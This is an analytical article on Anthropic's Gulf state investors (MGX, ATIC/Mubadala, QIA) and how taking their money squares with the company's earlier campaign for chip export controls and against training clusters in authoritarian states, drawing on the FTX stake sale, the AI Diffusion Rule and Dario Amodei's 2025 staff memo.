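# Anthropic's Gulf State Investors and Its Campaign Against Authoritarian AI

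## Who are the Gulf investors, and what was Anthropic's position before 2025?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Its leaders have argued publicly that authoritarian governments must not gain control of powerful AI, and they have urged Washington to restrict sales of the chips it needs. Yet two authoritarian governments, the hereditary Gulf monarchies of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, own part of the company through state investment funds and profit as its value rises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in July 2025 that the company would seek money from both countries. When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX had made a paper gain that Varghese, in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, put at $20 billion.

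Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, which is why it used the name "Anthropic, PBC" when it announced its draft filing for a stock-market listing (Anthropic, 2026). It can seek profit like any other corporation, but its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. This legal form doesn't limit who may invest.

Anthropic develops frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A developer has to pay for the computing power to create such a model before it can sell the result. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the rival developer xAI reportedly raised $6 billion in late 2024 to buy 100,000 AI chips, and that growing to a million chips could cost it another $54 billion. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) put Anthropic's spending on computing power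 at $1.25 billion a month or more, which is at least $15 billion a year. One investor described to Semafor "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in a single round, partly to expand its computing capacity. Its revenue was then running at more than $47 billion a year, yet it wanted far more cash than that. American investment firms led the round, but the Gulf's state funds are among the few investors that can commit billions of dollars at a time.

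### Shares, chips and licences

Investors give a company money in exchange for equity, a share of ownership that entitles them to part of the company's value. Voting shares also let them vote on matters such as who sits on the board. Companies can issue shares with few or no votes, so an investor can own a large stake without having much power. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or liquidated.

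AI chips are processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform the many parallel calculations AI models require. A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that a developer uses to create a model rather than run a finished one. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell listed goods, here advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. Chip controls are hard to enforce because, as CSIS points out, people can use the chips' computing power remotely without moving the hardware. Export controls cover goods and technology, so a foreign fund does not need an export licence just to buy shares in an AI company.

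### The funds and the people who run them

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns and finances from public revenue. Gulf states finance theirs mostly from oil and gas revenue. Mubadala is one of Abu Dhabi's funds. Its shareholder is Abu Dhabi's government, according to *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that represents a Mubadala subsidiary. Abu Dhabi is the largest of the UAE's seven emirates and holds most of the country's oil.

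In March 2024 Mubadala joined with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, and a state council on advanced technology to announce MGX, an investment firm focused on AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that the idea dated from 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, and that MGX is targeting more than $100 billion in assets. MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported that it had raised close to $50 billion for an AI fund, drawing on outside investors for the first time.

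Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, connects most of these bodies. He is the country's national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, and he chairs both G42 and MGX. G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a dissolved Emirati surveillance firm. CSIS describes Tahnoon as the head of a sovereign wealth empire reportedly worth $1.5 trillion. One foreign official told its researchers that Tahnoon expects AI to do any human job in the near future and regards this as a revolution in both national security and the economy. Another of the president's brothers, Sheikh Mansour, became chairman of Mubadala in 2023. Because the UAE's national security adviser chairs MGX, it is hard to treat the firm as an ordinary government-backed fund.

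Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), is worth $524 billion according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The emir appoints its board. Saudi Arabia's counterpart is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. PIF backs the AI company HUMAIN, which has invested in xAI. Semafor reviewed the Gulf's holdings in the leading AI developers in June 2026 and mentioned no Saudi stake in Anthropic.

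None of the three countries is a democracy. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies whose rulers choose the president from among themselves. It does not allow political parties, and its national council can only advise. In Qatar the emir, from the Al Thani family, holds executive power and appoints the cabinet. Qataris elected two thirds of their legislative council once, in 2021, and a referendum in November 2024 ended those elections. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, gave Qatar 25, the UAE 18 and Saudi Arabia 8 in the 2024 edition of its survey, and classed all three as "not free".

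### The sale of FTX's shares

Gulf state investors first acquired Anthropic shares through the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2021, FTX and its sister firm Alameda paid $500 million for 13.56% of Anthropic. New shares issued to later investors diluted that stake to 7.84%, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*. FTX collapsed in November 2022. The managers of its bankruptcy estate had to sell its remaining assets to repay customers who had lost their deposits, and the Anthropic shares were among the most valuable.

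In February 2024 the estate asked a Delaware court for permission to sell. The sales were to follow Anthropic's own "capital raising efforts", according to the motion quoted in Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, presumably so that the two would not compete for the same investors. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports that FTX also said it planned to work with Anthropic on the sale. Judge John Dorsey approved the plan on 22 February, as reported in Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump With Sale* (2024).

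A month later, on 22 March, the broadcaster CNBC cited anonymous sources who said that Anthropic had ruled out taking money from Saudi buyers. One source said that executives had cited national security. CNBC also reported that Anthropic was considering other sovereign wealth funds and named Mubadala as an interested party, as The Block summarises in *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*.

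The same day, the estate signed a contract to sell about two thirds of its shares. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), which the estate filed in court, lists 24 buyers, all paying $30.0045 a share. Clifton Bay is the new name of the Alameda company that held the stake. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, listed with "Mubadala" in brackets after its name. It agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares for almost exactly $500 million, the same sum FTX had paid for its whole stake. The next largest buyer, the trading firm Jane Street, took about $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity took $45 million. The sale totaled $884 million, of which a company owned by the Abu Dhabi state bought 57%.

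The estate sold its remaining 15 million shares a little over two months later for $452 million, with the venture capital fund G Squared as the largest buyer. The two sales raised about $1.3 billion in total, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. ATIC bought a little over a third of FTX's shares across both sales, or very roughly 3% of Anthropic. Hussain Sajwani, a private Emirati investor and chairman of the property developer DAMAC, paid $50 million for some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

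Formally, the seller was FTX's estate, which owed its duty to FTX's creditors. The contract let it keep seeking higher bids until the court approved the deal, and let it cut a buyer's allotment if someone else offered more. Anyone who objected had until 1 April to tell the court, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Anthropic received none of the proceeds, which went to the estate.

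Anthropic still had a say in the sale. To complete a purchase, the estate and the buyer had to exchange transfer documents, which Clifton Bay Investments defined to include an agreement with Anthropic and Anthropic's consent to the transfer. Each buyer also had to accept the company's existing shareholder agreements, including one on voting and one on rights of first refusal, which let existing parties buy shares on offer before an outsider can. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, citing CNBC, also reports that the founders had the right to reject potential investors, although they took no part in the fundraising.

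It is harder to tell how much of a veto this gave Anthropic. The contract calls for consent "as required under the terms" of Anthropic's shareholder agreements, so the grounds for a refusal depended on those agreements. Anthropic warned in 2026 that any transfer of its stock without board approval is void. But Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reports that restrictions on preferred stock vary more than those on common stock. FTX's shares were preferred, and a warning from 2026 is weak evidence about the terms in 2024. The best sign that Anthropic could turn buyers away is the reported exclusion of the Saudis. If it could refuse them, it could probably have refused ATIC as well, and nothing in the contract or the press reports suggests that it tried.

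National security does not clearly explain why one Gulf monarchy was acceptable as an investor and another was not. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and American officials had openly criticised G42's Chinese connections. But G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had sold its holdings in Chinese technology firms in November 2023, and Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, within weeks of the FTX contract. (Bloomberg later reported that the Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon.) An Abu Dhabi buyer may have been easier to defend in Washington that spring, but this is a guess based on the timing, and no known statement from Anthropic supports it.

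Anthropic's early position was less consistent than later accounts suggest. In 2026 Semafor wrote that the company had initially ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds and then backtracked. Bloomberg had earlier called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the 2024 sale, in which an Abu Dhabi state company became a shareholder through a process that called for Anthropic's consent. The only refusal specifically reported at the time concerned Saudi Arabia. Anthropic does seem to have avoided taking money directly from a Gulf government until September 2025, when it named QIA as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round.

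## What had Anthropic asked governments to do about chips and authoritarian AI?

Before July 2025, Anthropic's public case against authoritarian AI was about chips and data centres, not shareholders. Amodei set out the political aim in an October 2024 essay on the good AI might do. In January 2025 he argued for chip controls in a newspaper article and a second essay. That spring, Anthropic sent the US government specific requests.

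In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy. He thought it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats depend on. He therefore wanted democracies to "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

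Amodei tentatively proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing.

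It is unclear how this plan would treat autocracies that are friendly to the United States, such as the UAE and Qatar. The Biden administration named the UAE a "major defense partner" in 2024, and Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East. But neither is a democracy, so they could hardly belong to the coalition that sets the terms. The most natural reading is that they could share in AI's benefits in return for supporting the coalition, though they would then have to back the promotion of democracy, which threatens their rulers.

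### From chips to military power

Amodei made his fullest argument for chip controls in late January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a lower cost, which raised doubts about whether the controls worked. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than before.

Amodei started from scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve steadily as developers use more computing power to train them. As an illustration, he supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance for less money, and he guessed that the cost was falling about fourfold a year. He argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the need for chips, because smarter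 models are so valuable that companies put the savings into training them. He expected that making AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

Several American companies would have millions of chips, so the outcome depended on whether China got them too. If it did, Amodei feared that it would direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, could take the lead in everything. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI. Their lead might be brief, but it might also become permanent, because AI can help build better AI. In his view, only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

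The link between computing power and performance is the best supported part of this argument. The step from a temporary lead to a lasting one is much more speculative, and Amodei described it only as a possibility. DeepSeek's example didn't settle the matter, because the controls had not yet left the company seriously short of chips. It reportedly had about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had, and it used them to produce a model close to American ones that were seven to ten months older. Amodei's prediction was about the move from tens of thousands of chips to millions, which he thought smugglers could not supply because they could hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion.

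Amodei's essay was about China and did not mention the Gulf, but the same reasoning would apply to any government that controlled millions of chips, and the Gulf states had the money and energy to run them. He wanted to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and wrote in a footnote that the goal was not to deny "China or any other authoritarian country" the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life.

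The Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* on 6 January 2025. Amodei wrote it with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) warned that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in other countries that could still import American chips. They proposed that such countries should get the chips only if they promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centres met verifiable security standards. They also wanted to keep the largest and most critical data centres in the United States and "its closest partners". They did not define that phrase, but Abu Dhabi seems unlikely to have qualified, given its ties to China at the time.

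The company made a similar argument under its own name in February, after an international AI summit in Paris. Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. It wrote that democratic societies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use AI to establish global military dominance. It asked governments to pay more attention to the AI supply chain, including chips, chip-making equipment and cybersecurity.

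### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had meanwhile written much of this into regulation. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences worldwide to export advanced AI chips and the weights of models above a certain threshold. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for the best chips since 2023, and officials had spent months negotiating the terms on which G42 could have them. The officials wanted to replace such deals with standard terms.

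*With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy essentially as many chips as they liked. Adversaries such as China could buy effectively none. The rest fell into a middle tier with limits. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were in this tier because they were neither among the eighteen allies nor under the American arms embargoes that defined the bottom tier. India and many NATO members were also in the middle tier, so the tiers did not separate democracies from autocracies.

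The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the main limits for the middle tier:

| Route for a buyer in the middle tier | Limit, in advanced GPUs |
|---|---|
| Small order without a licence | About 1,700 an order, outside the national cap |
| Ordinary purchases | 50,000 per country |
| Ordinary purchases, if the government signs an agreement with Washington | 100,000 per country |
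| Purchases by a local company with approved security | 320,000 per company over two years |

These limits were looser than the national cap suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, explains in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that an approved company's chips did not count against its country's cap. So G42 could have applied for its own allowance of 320,000 chips, if it also promised not to use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. American cloud companies could also build in the Gulf, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7% of it in any one middle-tier country.

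Anthropic wanted the new administration to keep the rule and tighten it. Anthropic (2025) made most of its requests on 6 March, in a submission to the White House science office, and repeated them on 29 April in a formal comment to the Commerce Department. The rule let buyers order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic asked for a lower limit because, as it wrote in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a smuggler could make several purchases just under the existing one. It also wanted more money for enforcement. In March it asked for controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to China, and the administration imposed them in April.

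Anthropic's request about large data centres would have affected the Gulf most. It wanted any country with a high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies at one site. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and China's remote use of the chips, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. In return, countries in the middle tier could get more chips or move up a tier. None of these conditions concerned elections or civil liberties, so a rich autocracy could have met them all by distancing itself from China.

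Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also cited evidence that the earlier controls had worked. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI found that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training computation fivefold a year and Chinese developers threefold. But the United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022, about a year after the Chinese slowdown began, so the chip controls can't explain all of it. Anthropic also noted that Huawei's newest AI chip delivered half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200, which is firmer evidence of a Chinese handicap.

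### What Anthropic said about data centres in the Gulf

Anthropic objected publicly to moving American AI development to authoritarian countries. In its March submission, it warned that some authoritarian regimes were "actively courting American AI companies" with promises of cheap and abundant energy. It said that if developers trained models or stored model weights there, others could steal the technology, and foreign powers could disrupt the data centres or use them for coercion. The passage names no country, but its footnote cites two articles about data centres in the Middle East.

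It returned to the subject in April under the heading "The Danger of Offshoring AI Infrastructure". The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and Anthropic expected AI data centres to follow the same path without strong controls. There weren't enough chips and power equipment to build at home and abroad at once, so every large foreign site would take the place of an American one. Anthropic predicted that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centres to run its AI models and perhaps to train them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were still in the United States in May 2025.

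Anthropic did not object to foreign money in itself. It told the Commerce Department that, because of the rule and the shortage of chips, other nations could get large-scale computing power only by investing in American AI infrastructure and complying with American export controls. It presented this as an advantage of the rule. It also suggested aligning its conditions for chip exports with the administration's America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum that offered faster approval to investors from partner countries if they kept their distance from America's adversaries. Anthropic was already treating Gulf-style investment in the United States as preferable to American investment in the Gulf, though the investment it described was in data centres rather than shares in an AI developer.

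On 12 May 2025, three days before companies had to comply with the rule, the administration instead announced that it would rescind it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Anthropic had asked the administration to keep the rule in force while revising it, arguing that Chinese firms would use any pause to stockpile chips.

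That week President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced a planned five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it. In return, the UAE promised to help pay for data centres of equal power in America. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the UAE. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN was to get 18,000 Nvidia chips under a separate deal.

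The campus was far larger than anything American companies had planned in the UAE a few months earlier. According to CSIS, G42 and its data centre subsidiary were building three sites for Microsoft at the end of 2024, with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts, enough for 80,000 to 90,000 H100 chips. At the same ratio, five gigawatts would power at least 2.5 million. Amodei had written that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips. In its March submission, Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would require about five gigawatts by 2027, and it gave the same figure for 2028 in a July report on America's power needs. By Anthropic's own estimates, the finished campus could train a frontier model, although the several American companies sharing the site could use it to run finished models instead.

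Anthropic made both submissions before the Abu Dhabi agreement, so they are good evidence that it opposed this kind of project, but not that it campaigned against this one. Amodei was more direct in his July memo to staff, which referred to the company's opposition to large training clusters in the Middle East. Three days after the memo, Anthropic again called strict export controls crucial in its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, shared Anthropic's concern. In a letter, they asked the administration to make sure that the replacement rule encouraged companies to keep most of their frontier training in the United States. They also asked for strong security requirements for data centres overseas.

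### The case for selling to the Gulf

Nvidia publicly responded to Anthropic's April comment within days. Anthropic had written that smugglers hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling heavy and sensitive electronics this way. The spokesperson added that China had half of the world's AI researchers and that America could not win by manipulating regulators.

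Nvidia had a point about the anecdotes. Anthropic's source for the baby bump example was a report about a woman carrying more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are ordinary computer chips. Anthropic also cited a South Korean operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million. That is about $230 a chip, when by Anthropic's own figures an H100 cost more than $23,000, so these were not high-end AI chips either. Its better evidence was a Singapore case in which, according to Anthropic, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Nvidia's joke doesn't apply to that case, because smugglers who move AI chips in bulk can order whole servers through shell companies instead of hiding chips under their clothes.

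Nvidia and Anthropic both had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and export controls shrink its market. Anthropic buys computing power, and it noted in its comment that American developers could not get enough. Fewer exports would leave more chips for companies like Anthropic and hold back its Chinese competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted Anthropic's position with those of Nvidia and Microsoft, which was expanding in the UAE. These interests are a reason to judge the arguments separately from the companies that made them, but they don't show that any of the companies argued in bad faith.

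Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a more serious argument than the spokesperson's. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he persuaded President Trump to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again by arguing that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips than if it has none. The cloud company Oracle made a similar case about the rest of the world in *America Last* (2025), arguing that the Diffusion Rule would confine American firms to a small market and help Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. On this argument, Gulf states that could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones and settle into a Chinese system.

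In early 2025 China had few chips to offer them. Amodei and Pottinger pointed out that no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's AI chips existed outside China, which suggested that Huawei could not meet demand even at home. Winter-Levy reports that Biden officials had reached the same conclusion, but he warned that America's leverage may erode as China learns to make advanced chips at scale. The argument for strict limits therefore depends on how long that takes. Oracle thought the rule already overestimated the American lead.

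The best evidence for partnership comes from G42. Its representatives told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched the removal. One G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost a good part of its value. Microsoft's contract also reportedly forbade G42 to use its chips or services for surveillance. Huawei was citing Washington's slow licensing to tell Emirati officials that America was an unreliable partner. Microsoft officials claimed that if Washington granted the licences, they could "lock" the UAE into American technology, because switching would be so expensive.

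The CSIS researchers were sceptical of this last claim. Rich AI companies have enough engineers to switch systems, and G42 was deliberately designing its services to run on several makers' chips. Emirati officials also said repeatedly that they sided with America in AI because they believed its technology was better, which implies that they might reconsider if China caught up. The Emirates also maintained ties with China in other fields. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024, and that July the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang.

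G42's break with Huawei supports both sides. It shows that a Gulf company will give up Chinese equipment for American chips, but G42 did so because it needed a licence to get them. The Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic supported, offered the same bargain to all middle-tier countries. The two sides disagreed over how many chips to sell and whether the largest training clusters should be in the Gulf. The case for partnership is weaker here, because a country can depend on American chips and cloud services without hosting a site big enough to train a frontier model.

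### What Anthropic had committed itself to

Whether taking Gulf money contradicts this record depends on which commitment is meant. Anthropic's clearest commitment was that democracies should set the terms of AI. The phrase comes from Amodei's essay, but the company made the same demand in its Paris statement, and it told the Commerce Department that the United States should set the standards for the technology. It never said how much influence an authoritarian government could have over an AI developer before democracies no longer set the terms.

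Anthropic also stated that authoritarian states should not get the AI supply chain. It wanted to deny advanced chips to China altogether. For countries like the UAE, it accepted sales under conditions but objected to putting the largest data centres and the weights of frontier models there. This position was narrower than critics and supporters sometimes assume, and Anthropic's requests to Washington included no limit on who could own shares in an AI company.

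Anthropic did not make the much broader commitment to avoid anything that strengthens authoritarian rulers. Amodei came closest when he wrote that democracies should prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries, and when he warned that AI would leave the Chinese government freer to commit them. But he also wanted those countries to share in AI's scientific, medical and economic benefits, and drew the line at military dominance. A government can become much richer without becoming militarily dominant, and that kind of growth usually helps whoever is in power.

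## How did the 2025 memo justify taking the money?

Amodei explained the decision to Anthropic's staff in a Slack message on 20 July 2025. WIRED obtained the message and reported on it the next day. Only excerpts are public, so Amodei may have answered objections in unpublished passages. In the excerpts, he relies on the narrowest of Anthropic's earlier commitments, which was to keep the AI supply chain out of authoritarian hands.

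Put in order, they make the following argument:

1. The Gulf states have a "truly giant amount of capital" to invest, "easily $100B or more".
2. Anthropic wants to stay at the frontier of AI, and this is substantially harder without that money.
3. The danger in dealing with authoritarian governments lies in handing them the AI supply chain, the chips and data centres needed to build the most advanced AI. They could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.
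4. A narrowly scoped, purely financial investment gives them neither the supply chain nor leverage over Anthropic.
5. Gulf investors would probably put in many billions even if Anthropic agreed to nothing else.
6. Anthropic should therefore take what it can get on those terms and "hold firm if they ask" for more.

*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes Amodei on the size and value of the capital. The phrase "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries" appears in The American Bazaar, which takes it to mean Anthropic would keep control of its own decisions.

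The argument also assumes that the world is better off if Anthropic stays at the frontier, though the excerpts don't state this. The company has argued since 2023 that AI safety research requires access to the most capable models, so a developer that cares about safety has to build them. Amodei's staff knew this argument well. Readers who reject it will see only a company that wants money to keep up with its competitors. The argument could also justify almost any compromise that keeps Anthropic competitive, so premises 3 and 4 matter most because they are supposed to limit those compromises.

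Premise 2 is weaker than it sounds. Ten days after the memo, Amodei told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that Anthropic could compete on $20 billion with companies that had $100 billion, because its staff were so good, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). His claim makes the need for Gulf money look less urgent, though it doesn't contradict "substantially harder".

Amodei gave large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China as examples of what he meant by the supply chain. Anthropic opposed both. He had no objection to selling AI services in the Gulf. Tangermann's *So Much for Ethical AI* quotes him calling this a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told WIRED that the supply chain for frontier models should be on American soil, but that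 the company wanted to share AI's benefits and serve customers in the Middle East and elsewhere. Under this policy, Anthropic can take Gulf investment and sell AI services in the region while keeping the supply chain in America.

### What Amodei conceded

Amodei wrote that the investment would probably enrich "dictators". He called this "a real downside" and said he was not thrilled about it, but he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was too difficult a principle for a business to follow. He was right, since any publicly traded company would violate it if a bad person bought its shares.

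But the principle he chose to reject was a very demanding one. A company could accept that some bad people will profit from its success and still refuse to let a particular government become a part-owner. Anthropic had reportedly done something like this in 2024, when it ruled out Saudi money. In the published excerpts, he does not explain why the company could not apply the same rule to the UAE and Qatar.

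Amodei also conceded that the money might bring influence. A company that hopes a fund will invest again in the next round will find it "a bit harder to resist" the fund's requests. He called this soft power, and he worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some requests. This undercuts premise 4. He had described the investment as purely financial because it would give the investors no leverage, yet he expected them to have some. How much they have in practice depends on their formal rights and on how easily Anthropic can raise money elsewhere.

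The published passages do not specify what Amodei expected the funds to ask for, referring only to "these things" and "these other things". He most likely meant data centres or training clusters in the region, since he objected to those elsewhere in the memo. If so, "hold firm" applies only to those requests, and staff could not learn from it what the company should do if an investor asked it, for example, to soften its position on export controls or stay quiet about surveillance in the Emirates.

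"Hold firm" was also only an intention. The excerpts mention no cap on the amount and no board vote that would bind Anthropic once it received a large offer. Still, Amodei set the limit before he had the money, in writing and in front of employees who could hold him to it. The leak then made the limit public, so it became harder to go back on.

### The race to the bottom

In a section headed "Erosion of Standards", Amodei wrote that Anthropic had campaigned hard against big data centres in the Middle East because, without a central authority to block them, he expected a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". Nobody had prevented this race collectively, so Anthropic had to deal with it alone. Amodei believed most rivals now accepted putting their largest training runs, at five gigawatts, in the UAE or Saudi Arabia.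 Anthropic therefore had to regain some ground "while remaining less objectionable" than its rivals, and he regretted that it had come to this.

There was some evidence for such a race. In January, OpenAI had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project backed by MGX. In May, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang accompanied President Trump to the Gulf. Kurko points out that Anthropic was absent. Even Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, signed a deal with Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN through its cloud division.

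But the race was slower than the announcements implied. In the week of the memo, the newsletter Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Stargate had sharply scaled back its near-term plans. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) wrote that only one small data centre was being built that year. Amodei told Kantrowitz that some of the announced projects had no funding yet, and that he was "pretty confident" Anthropic's data centres would be roughly as large as its competitors'.

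In the same interview, Amodei told Kantrowitz that Meta had been offering Anthropic's employees enormous pay packages. He had announced on the company's Slack that Anthropic would not compromise its principles of fair pay to match them, and he said that few people had left. So Anthropic could keep a principle under competitive pressure, at least when doing so seemed to do the company little harm. It could also have stayed out of the race for Gulf money. When Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "stuck" with that race, he was judging that staying out would harm the company too much.

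The phrase "less objectionable" is also a poor guide to where the company should stop. It compares Anthropic with its rivals, so if they lower their standards, Anthropic can lower its own and still be less objectionable. If most of them really were content to train their largest models in the Gulf, Anthropic could have built smaller clusters there and still met that standard. The claim that the supply chain is dangerous in authoritarian hands rules this out, but the race gives no reason to.

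Amodei expected the public to accuse him of hypocrisy. Under the heading "Comms Headaches", he complained that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid" and so understood the real issues poorly. He argued that it is consistent to say nobody should be allowed to do X and then, if that policy fails and everyone else does X, to reluctantly do X as well.

### When can someone do what they want to ban?

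Many people follow this principle without embarrassment. A voter might want the government to collect another $1,000 from each of a million taxpayers to build a $1 billion hospital. If parliament rejects the tax and she sends in her $1,000 anyway, she is $1,000 poorer and the government has only a millionth of what the hospital costs. She would most like everyone to pay, but she would rather nobody paid than pay alone. These preferences don't conflict, so she can campaign for the tax while paying only what the law requires.

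Competition makes the case stronger, because a company that holds back alone also falls behind. Suppose that two AI developers are each deciding whether to make a deal with a Gulf fund. A deal gives a developer an advantage worth 3 points, at its rival's expense. Each deal also costs both developers 2 points, because they would both prefer authoritarian governments to have less money and influence. One developer's result then looks like this:

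| | Rival makes no deal | Rival makes a deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer makes no deal** | 0 | −5 |
| **Developer makes a deal** | +1 | −4 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is one point better off with a deal. But if both make deals, each ends up at −4, when each would have had 0 if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers should want a rule that stops them both, but without one, each has a reason to make a deal.

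If the advantage were worth 1 point instead of 3, the developer would do better to refuse a deal even when its rival accepted one. The principle explains how Amodei could want a ban on Gulf deals and still make one without contradicting himself. But the deal was a good idea only if the advantage to Anthropic was greater than the harm its own deal did, which depends on how badly the company needed the capital.

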